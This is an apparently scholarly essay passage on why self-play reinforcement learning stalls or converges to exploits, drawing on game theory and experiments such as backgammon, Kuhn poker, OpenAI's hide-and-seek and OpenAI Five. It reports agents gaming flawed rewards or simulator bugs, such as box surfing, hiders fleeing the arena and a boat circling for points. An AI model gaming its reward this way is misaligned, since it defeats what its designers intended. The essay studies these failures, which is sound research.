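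Backgammon appears to resist all three. It has no draws. The dice carry games into positions that neither player chose, so keeping a game inside X would take constant effort rather than one decisive move. A few lucky rolls can also reverse the result, which makes an easy win hard to give away. Blair and Pollack estimated that while the two sides' pieces can still hit each other, each player's chance of winning typically stays between about 15% and 85%. Almost every move can therefore affect the result, so the learner can learn from it. In many other games, an early mistake makes the rest of the game hopeless, and the learner gains nothing from the remaining moves.

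They show that simple hill climbing can also learn backgammon well, which supports the idea that the game matters more than the algorithm. But they present their explanation as a hypothesis, and they warn that adding randomness to another game will not necessarily make it learnable. The randomness has to prevent collusion, for instance by making it impossible to keep play within one region.

### Rewards that both sides can collect

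Collusion is easier when the training reward allows both sides to gain, as a shaped reward that pays for gold can.

As an illustration, suppose two agents each choose whether to farm (gather resources) or fight, and receive these training rewards, with the row agent's reward first:

| | Column farms | Column fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Row farms** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row fights** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both agents farm, each gets 5, and an agent that switches to fighting gets only 4. Mutual farming is therefore an equilibrium. If the opponent fights with probability q, farming earns 5 − 4q on average and fighting earns 4 − 2q, so fighting pays only if q is above one half. In self-play, where both agents have the same q, natural policy gradient gives

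dq/dt = q(1−q)(2q−1).

If q is below one half, it falls towards zero. Training will then not produce agents that can win fights, even if the designers wanted them, and the opponent will not correct this because it is farming too.

Mutual fighting is also an equilibrium, since an agent that farms alone gets 1 instead of 2. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start. Early in training, agents that cannot yet fight well will probably lose more by fighting than the table shows, which favors farming.

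Now subtract the opponent's reward from each agent's own:

| | Column farms | Column fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Row farms** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **Row fights** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

Fighting now earns 3 more than farming whatever the opponent does, so mutual farming is no longer an equilibrium. The learning equation becomes dq/dt = 3q(1−q). The threshold has disappeared, and q rises from any starting point above zero. It climbs from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 1.5 time units.

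OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward in OpenAI Five to rule out situations like mutual farming. The subtraction also rewards defence, because a team that saves a tower avoids losing the points the enemy would have earned by destroying it.

Subtraction can reduce how much the agents collect. In the example, an agent that attacks a farmer gives up 1 point to take 4 from its opponent, and once both agents fight, they collect 2 each instead of 5. This suits a designer who wants an agent that wins, but if the designer wanted as much gathering as possible, subtraction eliminates the intended behaviour, which was mutual farming.

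Subtracting the opponent's score also doesn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose two boats race on a course like the one where an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, and neither can affect the other's score. If each boat's reward is its own points minus the other's, the game is zero-sum in points, but each boat is subtracting a number it cannot change. The ranking of its policies therefore stays the same, and circling still scores best even though points don't measure who wins the race.

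### Changing alone and changing together

A zero-sum reward between two teams leaves a problem inside each team. OpenAI Five used a setting called team spirit to control how much each hero's reward depended on the team average. At 0, each hero received only its own reward; at 1, it received only the team average. OpenAI raised the setting during training, and in a second, shorter run, Berner and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.8. As team spirit approaches 1, the game among the five heroes approaches a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward.

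*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains why a central planner can find the best outcome of a common-payoff game but independent learners may not, even though the players have no conflict of interest. A planner that chooses everyone's actions can treat the team as a single agent and pick the best combination. Independent learners each choose only their own actions, and the single-agent description leaves out how they would settle on the same combination.

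Choosing whether to leave the lane is a common-payoff game with two equilibria, one in which all five heroes stay and one in which all five leave. Better opponents put pressure on the team as a whole, but that pressure does not coordinate the heroes to leave at the same time. In self-play, the enemy team is a copy with the same habit, so the heroes never meet a team that has spread out across the map. The convergence theorems for two players apply to two teams only if each team learns as a single player would.

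Randomness does not reliably help the players to switch. Suppose two teammates can each take a safe action, which earns 2 whatever the other does, or try a plan, which earns each of them 3 if both try it but earns nothing for a player who tries it alone. The plan is worth trying only if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to join in. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, the safe action earns 2 and the plan 1.5. Game theorists therefore call the safe equilibrium *risk-dominant* and the better one *payoff-dominant*. According to Garrido-Merchán, independent learners whose choices are noisy tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In this example, the plan stops being the better choice once the partner deviates from it more than a third of the time, while the safe action remains better until the partner deviates from it more than two thirds of the time. An entropy bonus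 could therefore lead the pair away from the better outcome.

*Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) is relevant to how long a poor equilibrium can last. It studies a relative of self-play in which two populations of strategies evolve against each other. In each generation, the algorithm copies successful pairs of strategies, one from each population, and randomly mutates the copies. The theorems concern strict equilibria, where a player who changes strategy alone always ends up worse off.

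For one such algorithm, suppose at least 9/16 of the possible pairs are at a strict equilibrium and mutation leaves a pair unchanged more than about 79% of the time. The populations will then almost certainly keep that share at the equilibrium for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Benford and Lehre checked bounds of this kind on three zero-sum games with populations of 10,000, and the observed limits fell between the theoretical ones.

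The theorem applies to bad strict equilibria as well as good ones, although Benford and Lehre intended it as reassurance that an algorithm will not forget a good solution once it has found one. In the first farm-and-fight table, mutual farming and mutual fighting are both strict equilibria, so the theorem implies that large populations could stay at either. Stronger mutation would move a population away from a bad equilibrium, but Benford and Lehre also prove that mutation above a certain strength prevents their algorithms from reliably keeping any single solution, including a good one. Their theorems are about evolving populations and do not give persistence times for neural networks trained by policy gradient.

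### Training that goes in circles

An exploit may also return after an opponent breaks it. Suppose a trick beats ordinary play, a special counter beats the trick, and ordinary play beats the counter. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle from ordinary play to the trick, then to the counter, and back to ordinary play, even though each new policy beats the one before.

Such a relationship, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, is called non-transitive. The trick keeps returning because of strategy collapse, in which training replaces the counter with a strategy that does better against ordinary play once no agent uses the trick.

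Exploitability may not show whether a run like this is making progress. Schmid points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best-responding opponent beats both every time. An agent could go from always resigning to playing strong chess without any change in its exploitability.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that cycles in real games can be very long. The proof uses strategies that encode an identification number in their early moves. Each strategy decodes its opponent's number, then deliberately wins or loses according to a table. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, there can be about 2ⁿ such strategies, with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle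 of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota 2 or Quake allows at least 36,000 bits.

No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof doesn't show that training ever reaches them. But it does show that real games have more than a few cycles, so we can't assume that training could deal with them one by one.

### The spinning top and the number of opponents

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the strategies of most games people enjoy form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents general skill, and the width at each height represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again towards the best play.

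In the simplest version, strategies fall into separate layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. If an agent trains against a single opponent, it can keep finding new ways to win without leaving its layer, just as paper beats rock and scissors beats paper. But if it has to beat every member of a pool that contains a whole layer, it needs a strategy from a higher layer. A strategy from the layer in the pool would only draw against itself, and one from a lower layer would lose to every strategy in that layer.

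The size of the layer therefore determines how many opponents are enough to guarantee progress. One opponent is enough if the game has no cycles. In the wide middle of the spinning top, the guarantee may require a very large pool of opponents, but the required number falls as the agents get stronger. An agent that starts with knowledge from human games, or that can search ahead, may start above the widest part and need fewer opponents.

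Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on samples of strategies from nine real games. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by varying how far standard search programs looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. They then simulated learning with pools of different sizes. Each pool began with the weakest players, and at each step they replaced the pool's oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the pool on average.

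With small pools, learning cycled in every game. Larger pools reached higher levels of play but still got stuck in cycles short of the best play. Above a critical size, which varied between games, almost all runs reached the strongest strategies. This result depends on the game's structure. In the Disc game, an artificial game built around cycles, no pool was large enough.

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play, using online databases with more than a billion games. They grouped players by rating, calculated each group's score against every other, and counted the three-way cycles. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and rarer above and below. In a simulation like the one by Czarnecki and colleagues, learning converged when the pool held at least 50 rating groups.

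This support is weaker than it may appear, because when two rating groups had never played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the score predicted by their ratings, and predicted scores cannot form cycles. These gaps are probably most common at the extreme ratings, where there are few players, so the method may have caused part of the narrowing at both ends. Each rating group is also an average over many people with different styles. The figure of 50 is therefore a poor guide to how many trained agents a chess program would need as opponents.

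The theory has practical limits too. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the size of the widest layer without working through the entire game, which would already solve it. A varied pool is not enough either, because its policies can lose in countless ways that teach an opponent nothing. The theory also depends on training finding a policy that beats the whole pool whenever one exists. An agent stuck on a plateau or in a local optimum may not find one, even when the pool contains every opponent it needs.

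### More than two players

With three or more players, even a zero-sum reward gives little protection. For example, the first farm-and-fight table becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and pays out all the points. Mutual farming is still an equilibrium for the other two, who profit at the third player's expense. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so they cannot both benefit from a shared habit.

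An equilibrium is also less useful in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. Schmid notes that different equilibria in these games can give a player different rewards. If one player follows its part of one good equilibrium and another follows its part of a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. An agent whose training reached an equilibrium might therefore play perfectly with the copies it trained with but badly with anyone else.

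Garrido-Merchán cites results showing that if each player adjusts its policy without using the other players' rewards, no rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Most reinforcement learning agents adjust this way. They also treat the other players as part of a fixed environment, which is accurate only while those players are not learning.

### Exploits that have no counter

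In all these cases, self-play falls short of the best play that the game allows, but an exploit can also survive because self-play has found the best play. Suppose a bug makes a player invulnerable after a certain sequence of moves, so that a policy e that uses the bug never loses on average to any other policy. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, two copies of e score zero on average against each other, and if one switches to another policy, it scores zero or less. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium and e has zero exploitability.

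If e beats every other policy, the only equilibrium is for both players to use e. An equilibrium policy in such a game does not lose on average to any opponent, but a player who sometimes did something other than e would lose on average to e. A learning rule that is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium will therefore converge to the exploit and stay there. A larger pool of opponents will not change this, because none of them can beat e. The designers have to correct the code or change the rules.

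An opponent can break an exploit if a counter exists, and one sometimes exists even for a bug in the physics. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over walls, and hiders learned to stop them by locking the boxes in place.

But the existence of a counter does not mean that the exploit will disappear. Suppose the trick beats ordinary play by an average of a points, the counter beats the trick by b, and ordinary play beats the counter by c. If these are the only three strategies, then at equilibrium a player uses the trick with probability

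c/(a + b + c).

When a, b and c are all 1, players use the trick a third of the time. If the counter loses only 0.1 points to ordinary play, they use the trick about 5% of the time, and they stop using it entirely only if the counter loses nothing. The trick's frequency at equilibrium therefore depends on the size of that loss, and further self-play cannot reduce the frequency below that level.

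## Controlled experiments in small games

Any of these mechanisms could keep a self-play agent from reaching its best possible play, but researchers can't tell from theory alone which of them affects a particular agent. In a small game, they can repeat the training many times, change one condition and measure how far each agent ends up from good play. In the smallest games, they can calculate the best play exactly. Backgammon is too large for that, so researchers have compared agents against a fixed program instead.

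### A backgammon player that stopped improving

Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon became one of the best backgammon players in the world through self-play. Its learning rule, temporal-difference learning, moves the network's prediction of the result towards the prediction it makes one move later. To find out whether the rule or the game deserved the credit, Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, replaced the rule with simple hill climbing. Their player was a neural network with 3,980 adjustable weights, all zero at the start, which chose whichever legal move led to the position it scored highest. Training repeated three steps:

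1. Add random noise to the weights of the current champion to make a mutant.
2. Play several games between the two.
3. Make the mutant the new champion if it wins more than half of them.

The networks improved quickly at first and then became mediocre. Pollack and Blair blamed luck, since it can take hundreds of games to tell two similar backgammon players apart, and a lucky mutant could easily replace a better champion. They made the matches fairer by playing games in pairs, with the same dice rolls but the order of play reversed. They also required a mutant to win three games out of four, and when one did, they moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards the mutant's.

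By 20,000 generations, the revised method won about 33% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. Then its results began to falter too. Mutants were beating the champion more often than they had early in training, and with so few games per match, many probably won by luck. If the games were independent, a mutant only as good as the champion would win at least three out of four 31% of the time. Pollack and Blair raised the requirement to five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000, which would cut that chance to 11% and then 3.5%. With these stricter rules, the network reached 40% against Pubeval after 100,000 generations.

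The stricter rule could also stop learning altogether. Only one of ten more runs on the same schedule produced a competitive player. In the other nine, the requirement apparently rose before mutants were winning often enough, and then hardly any could meet it. When Pollack and Blair raised the requirement only after mutants' success rate had passed 15%, all ten runs produced competitive players. A badly timed increase can therefore cause a stall that looks like a limit of self-play.

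They also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, using networks saved at generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the first run as the fixed opponents. Learning was fast against the weakest until the network was winning most of its games, and slow against the strongest until the network began to win some. Self-play against the current champion did better than all three, on averages of four runs. The champion was always at about the right level, and its weaknesses could disappear as training went on, whereas a fixed opponent's weaknesses remained exploitable.

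Pollack and Blair credit these results largely to backgammon's dice, absence of draws and frequent reversals, which work against collusion. Monopoly has dice too, but a player who buys property early builds a growing lead.

Blair and Pollack estimated that each player's chance of winning usually stays between 15% and 85%, based on games their final network played against itself. For each move number, they collected 100 games in which the two sides' pieces could still hit each other at that point, then played out each position 200 times with different dice. The chance of winning stayed near 50% early on and spread out gradually. But they did not repeat the measurements in a game where self-play had failed, or change the dice to see whether learning suffered, so the link between reversibility and successful learning remains a conjecture.

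It is also unclear how successful the learning was. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested one of his 1992 networks, which had almost the same architecture, and it won 55.7% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated that the gap was worth 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average human player and a world-class one. His own attempt at hill climbing reached only 41%. When it stopped improving, the network's weights were still very small. A network with such small weights behaves almost linearly, adding up separate features of a position without representing how they interact. Tesauro suggested that hill climbing had found only the best linear approximation to good play.

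Both networks learned by self-play in the same game, so neither self-play nor backgammon can explain why one stalled so much lower. The hill climber's architecture could represent a better-scoring policy, but its learning rule did not find one, which fits case (a). The hill climber may have been on a plateau rather than at a true local optimum, since Tesauro acknowledged that much longer training might have found the nonlinear solution.

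### Playing the same game over and over

Tetris Link also has dice, but *A New Challenge* (Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat, 2020) leaves them out. In its two-player version, players take turns dropping four-square blocks into an upright board. A player scores a point for each block in a connected group of at least three blocks of their colour, and loses a point for each hole, up to two points per turn. A player can have up to 162 possible moves.

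The experiments used PPO to train neural networks with three different rewards. With a shaped reward for points and connected groups, minus a penalty for illegal moves, self-play reached a local optimum after about 3,200 steps on average. The average score was −5.6, meaning players lost more points than they earned. With a reward for points alone, self-play took about 6,200 steps to reach a local optimum, and the average score was −6.9. With a reward only for winning, training had not settled when it ended at 10,000 steps, and the score was −12.25. The shaped reward produced the best play of the three, but learning also stopped earliest under it.

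With three layers of 128 units instead of two layers of 64, networks that trained only against themselves still ended up repeating the same game, with the same reward each time.

In a game without dice, two copies of a policy that always plays its top-ranked move will play an identical game every time. One of the team's hand-written programs broke ties at random, yet it produced only seven different games in 10,000 against itself. A learner that repeats games in this way gets no information about any other way to play, which is an extreme case of the narrowing that Blair and Pollack describe.

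Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues then trained five agents against each other in random order. The reward now rose until about 1.5 million steps and then fell. The variety of opponents kept the agents learning, but they did not learn to play well. In a tournament, the three hand-written programs finished above every trained agent. Experienced human players had already won most of their few games against two of those programs.

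The late fall in reward could mean that the agents were getting worse or that their opponents had become better at blocking, since part of the reward came from an agent's own points. The study has no exact measure of exploitability that could settle this.

One agent in the study had a different problem. It learned the four weights in the hand-written programs' scoring formula, and its reward was its own score minus the opponent's, plus a bonus for connected blocks. It gave most weight to blocking the opponent and none to its own score. It usually earned positive rewards but rarely won. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues attribute this to subtracting the opponent's score. But the player with the higher score wins, so a losing agent can only get a positive reward through the bonus. If the bonus is the cause, this is closer to case (b), in which the reward itself favours the wrong policy.

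### Which equilibrium self-play reaches

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, used a three-player game to test whether self-play prepares an agent for opponents who already have a strategy. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone scores 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority gain ½ point each and the third player loses 1. In every game, the agent's two opponents each chose 1 with probability 0.51, so choosing 1 earns the agent about 0.01 points per game on average, and choosing 0 loses about 0.01.

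All the agents updated their strategies with Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies an action's probability by a larger factor the better the action performs. The self-play agents trained against copies of themselves, while the last agent in the table trained against the actual opponents. Each method had 100 runs.

| Training | Ended at 0 (worse) | Ended at 1 (better) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% | 48% |
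| Self-play, starting from the opponents' strategy | 48% | 52% |
| Same, with regularisation of 0.00001 | 50% | 50% |
| Same, with regularisation of 0.0001 | 46% | 54% |
| Same, with regularisation of 0.001 | 42% | 58% |
| Same, with regularisation of 0.01 | 42% | 58% |
| Hedge against the actual opponents | 0% | 100% |

Regularisation here penalises an agent for moving away from the opponents' strategy. Even with the strongest penalty, the agent ended up with the worse action in 42% of runs.

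This is because, if every copy chooses 1 with probability q, choosing 1 instead of 0 changes the average reward by q² − (1−q)² = 2q − 1. The copies therefore move towards 1 if q is above one half and towards 0 if it is below, just as in the first farm-and-fight table. A start at 0.51 is barely on the right side of the boundary.

The updates also depend on randomly sampled actions, so one early sample can largely decide where a run ends. The learner gets no useful signal until the two sampled copies make the same choice, and at q = 0.51 only 52% of these agreements are on 1. At the learning rate Ge and colleagues used, an agreement in the first round moves q to about 0.71 if it is on 1 and to about 0.31 if it is on 0.

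If the opponents chose 1 with probability 0.9, two copies starting from that strategy would agree on 1 about 81 times as often as on 0, and self-play would rarely reach the wrong equilibrium. The game shows that chance can determine which equilibrium training reaches when it starts near a boundary, but it doesn't show how often real training starts there.

In a second game, thirty players each choose A, B or C. If more than 20% choose A, B beats A and C, and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats A and B, and B still beats A. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose C. The opponents chose A 39.9% of the time and B 60%, so B was the best choice. But every run of every self-play method converged to C, losing an average of 12.67 points per game, while Hedge trained against the actual opponents chose B and gained 1 point.

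In both games, the self-play agents' training reward averaged zero, as it must for identical copies in a symmetric zero-sum game, and no copy could gain by changing its strategy alone. Their strategies failed only against outsiders, which is case (c). Hedge trained against the actual opponents and so had information that self-play from scratch never had, but its strategies were not safe either. In the majority vote, two hostile opponents could make any of the trained agents lose a full point per game.

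### When one side has no choices left

A losing agent may also have nothing better to do. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by taking legal moves away from one player in the middle of training. The study measures what remains by contingent action capacity, the number of reachable information sets in which the player still has at least two legal actions. (An information set is a group of situations that look the same to a player, such as holding a king after the opponent has bet.) A weighted version allows for how often play reaches each one:

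CAC_w = Σ ρ(h) · 1[|A(h)| ≥ 2],

where ρ(h) is the probability of reaching information set h, A(h) is the set of legal actions there, and the last factor is 1 if there are at least two such actions and 0 otherwise.

The main test used Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. Each player puts in 1 point and receives one card. At equilibrium, the first player loses about 0.056 points per hand. Halfway through 20,000 hands, Kujur removed some or all of the first player's options to bet or call. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action. The results are averages over 20 runs.

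| First player's remaining choices | Result against a fixed equilibrium opponent | Result in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None: must check, then fold to a bet | −0.221 | −0.926 |
| One: may call or fold after a bet | −0.053 | −0.065 |
| Two: the full game | −0.053 | −0.034 |

The first player had no choices left and folded whenever the opponent bet. The self-play opponent learned to bet nearly every time and won almost the full point. An opponent with a fixed equilibrium strategy won much less. Most of the loss therefore came from the opponent's learning rather than from the missing moves alone.

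Kujur repeated the no-choice test with five other algorithms: SARSA, a relative of Q-learning; DQN, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network; the policy gradient methods REINFORCE and PPO; and NFSP, which also learns an average of its past play. SARSA lost 0.927 points per hand and DQN lost 0.994. REINFORCE, PPO and NFSP each lost about 0.50.

The study counts all of these as collapses, but the last three results are ambiguous because those opponents may have learned very little. An opponent that bet at random half the time would also win 0.50 per hand, since the first player loses 1 point by folding and a hand without betting averages 0 points.

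The other games were matching pennies, two versions of a larger poker game called Leduc, and Liar's Dice, in which players make rising claims about hidden dice or challenge the last claim. Liar's Dice with one die each has 24,576 information sets. When Kujur removed every claim and left only challenges, the player lost just 0.032 per game, because it could still choose when to challenge. It lost 0.524 when it always had to take the lowest legal action. How many kinds of move a player has therefore matters less than whether it can still respond to its situation.

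Restoring the missing moves in Kuhn poker reversed the loss. Over five runs, the average result was −0.035 before the moves were removed, −0.927 without them, and −0.025 after they were restored. An entropy bonus did not help while the moves were missing, because a player with only one legal action cannot make its choices more random.

Kujur acknowledges that the no-choice game is a best-response problem by construction, because the opponent only has to find the best reply to a fixed policy. The constrained player is not in a local optimum in any useful sense, because it has no other policy to move to. Kujur argues that the real finding is the sharp change when one choice remains.

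But this choice is unusually valuable in Kuhn poker. The first player can always check on its first move and still get the full equilibrium value if it calls and folds correctly afterwards, so it loses nothing at equilibrium by keeping only that later decision. In the study's theory, the benefit of a retained choice is the probability of reaching it multiplied by how much good play there improves on the forced move. A choice that the player rarely reaches, or that hardly affects the result, therefore gives little protection. The experiments do not show that one decision is enough in other games.

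The study also tested a population method called Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly adds a policy trained against a mixture of the stored ones. The losses were smaller than in ordinary self-play, but they grew with population size, from 0.275 with three policies to 0.418 with five and 0.598 with fifteen. Kujur nevertheless describes this as an improvement with population size. One possible reason for the increase is that a larger population gives the opponent more rounds to find the best reply.

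### Measuring cycles

In the Kuhn poker experiment, there was one best reply to learn, and training stayed at it. In rock-paper-scissors, however, every predictable policy has a counter. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) used a version with ten rounds per game in which agents remember the last three. They trained PPO agents with several ways of choosing opponents, saved 100 versions of each agent over 12,800 games, and played each agent's versions against one another.

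- Agents that played only their latest version learned to beat the version just before them but cycled between winning and losing against older ones.
- Agents that drew opponents evenly from their whole history beat most of their earlier versions.
- Agents that drew only from the more recent half of their history often lost to versions they no longer met.
- Agents that drew from their whole history but strongly favoured recent versions also cycled. Hernandez and colleagues had designed this rule to correct a bias in even sampling, which over a whole run selects early versions more often because they have been available for longer.
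- PSRO showed some forgetting. Versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26, and the losses grew as training went on.

Storing old opponents was therefore not enough to prevent cycles. The agents also had to keep meeting them.

A second comparison by Hernandez and colleagues complicates this. They treated each agent's saved versions as a population and compared the populations when each used its best mixture of members. By this measure, the agent trained only against its latest version did as well as the others or better. It had quickly cycled through rock, paper and scissors, and a random mixture of the three is an equilibrium. Its saved versions could therefore play well as a mixture, although the latest one alone was easy to beat.

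The win-rate results come from one training run per method, although the team says they are typical of many. Each pair of versions played only 30 games, so a measured win rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Beating old versions is also an imperfect sign of progress in this game, because an agent that played at random would be unbeatable on average but would only break even against every opponent.

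### From small games to larger ones

Researchers built or altered several of these games to make self-play fail, so the experiments can identify a cause of failure but cannot show how common it is. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues provide broader evidence in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). They wrote programs to calculate exact exploitability in five large games with hidden information, then compared algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Specialised methods, developed because ordinary self-play supposedly failed in such games, did not outperform generic policy gradient methods like PPO. Cycling in rock-paper-scissors is therefore a poor reason to expect PPO to do worse than a specialised method in a larger game.

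But these comparisons provide little evidence about exploration. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that the games in earlier work, including those used by Rudolph and colleagues, posed little or no exploration challenge with sparse rewards. An agent in such games is unlikely to face the long plateaus and joint plans that can keep a single learner from a better strategy. The paper introduces two-player zero-sum games that have longer horizons and are harder to explore, but in which researchers can still calculate exploitability quickly.

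Exact measurement becomes impractical in a game as large as Dota 2, and agents for such games use neural networks. The agent that recovered in Kuhn poker used a table with a separate value for each action in each information set, so learning in one situation could not damage the values it had learned for another. Kujur warns that deeper networks might not recover in the same way, because training during the collapse could corrupt their internal representations.

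## Observations of large training runs in hide-and-seek and Dota 2

In games too large for exact measurement, the evidence about exploits comes mainly from engineers who watched their agents play, noted what looked wrong, and tried a remedy. Sometimes they checked the remedy by training without it. OpenAI published two detailed accounts of this kind in 2019, one about hide-and-seek in a physics simulator and one about OpenAI Five.

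### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders against one to three seekers. The play area contained randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. At each later step, each hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Each seeker received the opposite reward. No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

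A single policy, trained by PPO, controlled both sides. It passed through six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Total episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the fort | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
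| 5 | Seekers ride a box to the fort and jump in | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the spare boxes before building | Later still |

Riding a box, which the team called box surfing, exploited a flaw in the simulation. An agent's move action pushed its body even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box too. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box at the edge of the play area, then rode it to the fort. In response, the hiders learned to lock the boxes through self-play, without any change to the code.

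But this correction was slow to start and incomplete. After the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the seekers needed about 270 million episodes to discover surfing, more than twice as many as in all the training before the hiders learned to lock them. Baker and colleagues had believed that locking the ramps would be the last stage. If they had stopped at 300 million episodes, they would have reported a long plateau as a stable outcome. During the plateau, the seekers were in case (a), since a better-scoring strategy existed and training had not yet reached it.

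The hiders' average reward also kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time to lock them all. Surfing is case (c), a trick that works only on unprepared opponents, when the hiders have time to lock every box but haven't learned to. When they don't have time, surfing may be the seekers' best play, which is case (b).

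Hiders also learned to leave the play area, shielding themselves with boxes as they ran. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised OpenAI's findings, this happened only in rare cases when there was no penalty for leaving, and the hiders then ran endlessly. Baker and colleagues do not describe any counter-strategy by the seekers. They discouraged the behaviour by giving agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If this penalty applied at every step, like the other rewards, one step outside cancelled the reward from ten steps of successful hiding.

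Running away fits case (b), and the remedy was to change the reward. Because the behaviour was rare, most runs without the penalty would have looked normal. So a training run that shows no exploit is only weak evidence that the reward is sound.

Penalties don't always work so well. In another version of the game, the seekers tried to collect 50 pieces of food and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not yet move, and boxed them in.

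The team had penalized hiders for standing near the outer walls after the preparation phase. When they applied the penalty throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the middle and pushed the seekers away with a long box. Learning this took twice as much training, but the seekers still ended up in the corner. The penalty discouraged one way of trapping the seekers, but the hiders could still gain reward by trapping them another way. Whether this was an exploit depends on the intended goal, since the hiders did protect the food.

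### When hide-and-seek stopped early

The six stages depended on variety in the training games. Games with one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shapes still produced all six, as long as the walls and starting positions varied. Without walls, teams of varying sizes reached only four stages and single hiders reached two. In two of the single-hider settings, the hider ran away carrying a box as a movable shield and never built a fort.

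Baker and colleagues see this as an exploration problem, because only a very specific sequence of actions with the boxes and ramps leads to more reward. But without walls, a fort needs more boxes, and one hider might not have time to build it, so the shield could be the best available strategy. Placing a hider trained with walls in the game without them would help settle this. If it earned more than the hider with the shield, the shield would be case (a).

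Batch size, the amount of play used for each update, also mattered. With the default batch of 64,000 short segments, agents took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to learn to lock the ramps. Runs with half that batch size needed nearly the same number of episodes, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged. OpenAI said more narrowly in a blog post about the experiment that these runs did not learn to lock the ramps within the allowed number of episodes, so they may have been on a plateau that more training would have crossed.

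In another comparison, the researchers changed only the network that predicts future rewards during training. This network normally received information about the whole play area, including what was hidden from the agent. When it received only what the agent could see, the agents never progressed past the seekers' use of ramps within the same computing budget. The rules and the agents' possible actions were the same in both runs, so the better strategies were still available. This is the clearest example of case (a) in the hide-and-seek results, though here too the agents may only have needed more training.

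A further variant offered the hiders food that kept reappearing at new places near the centre. To eat it safely, they had to build a fort around the whole region where it could appear. They learned to do so after 15 billion steps of experience when each side of that region was a sixth of the width of the play area, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth. When it was a quarter, they settled on a small fort and ignored the food. The steep rise in training time suggests that the large fort had become too hard to discover, but nobody showed that the hiders could have built it in time with their eight boxes.

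### Five heroes in one lane

The main training run of OpenAI Five lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. Restarting after every change to the game or the code would have cost too much, so the team transferred the trained parameters to each new version. It called this procedure surgery and performed it more than twenty times. The agent had therefore already learned other ways to play by the time each new item, action or observation became available.

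Agents were already keeping all five heroes in one lane before that run. OpenAI had described its remedy, lane assignment, by 25 June 2018, five days before the run began. At the start of each training game, the system randomly assigned each hero to some of the lanes, and it penalised the hero for leaving them before a randomly chosen time in the game. In the final list of rewards, the penalty was 0.15 points per second. At the raw rates, a hero lost 9 points for a minute in the wrong lane, almost twice what it received for winning.

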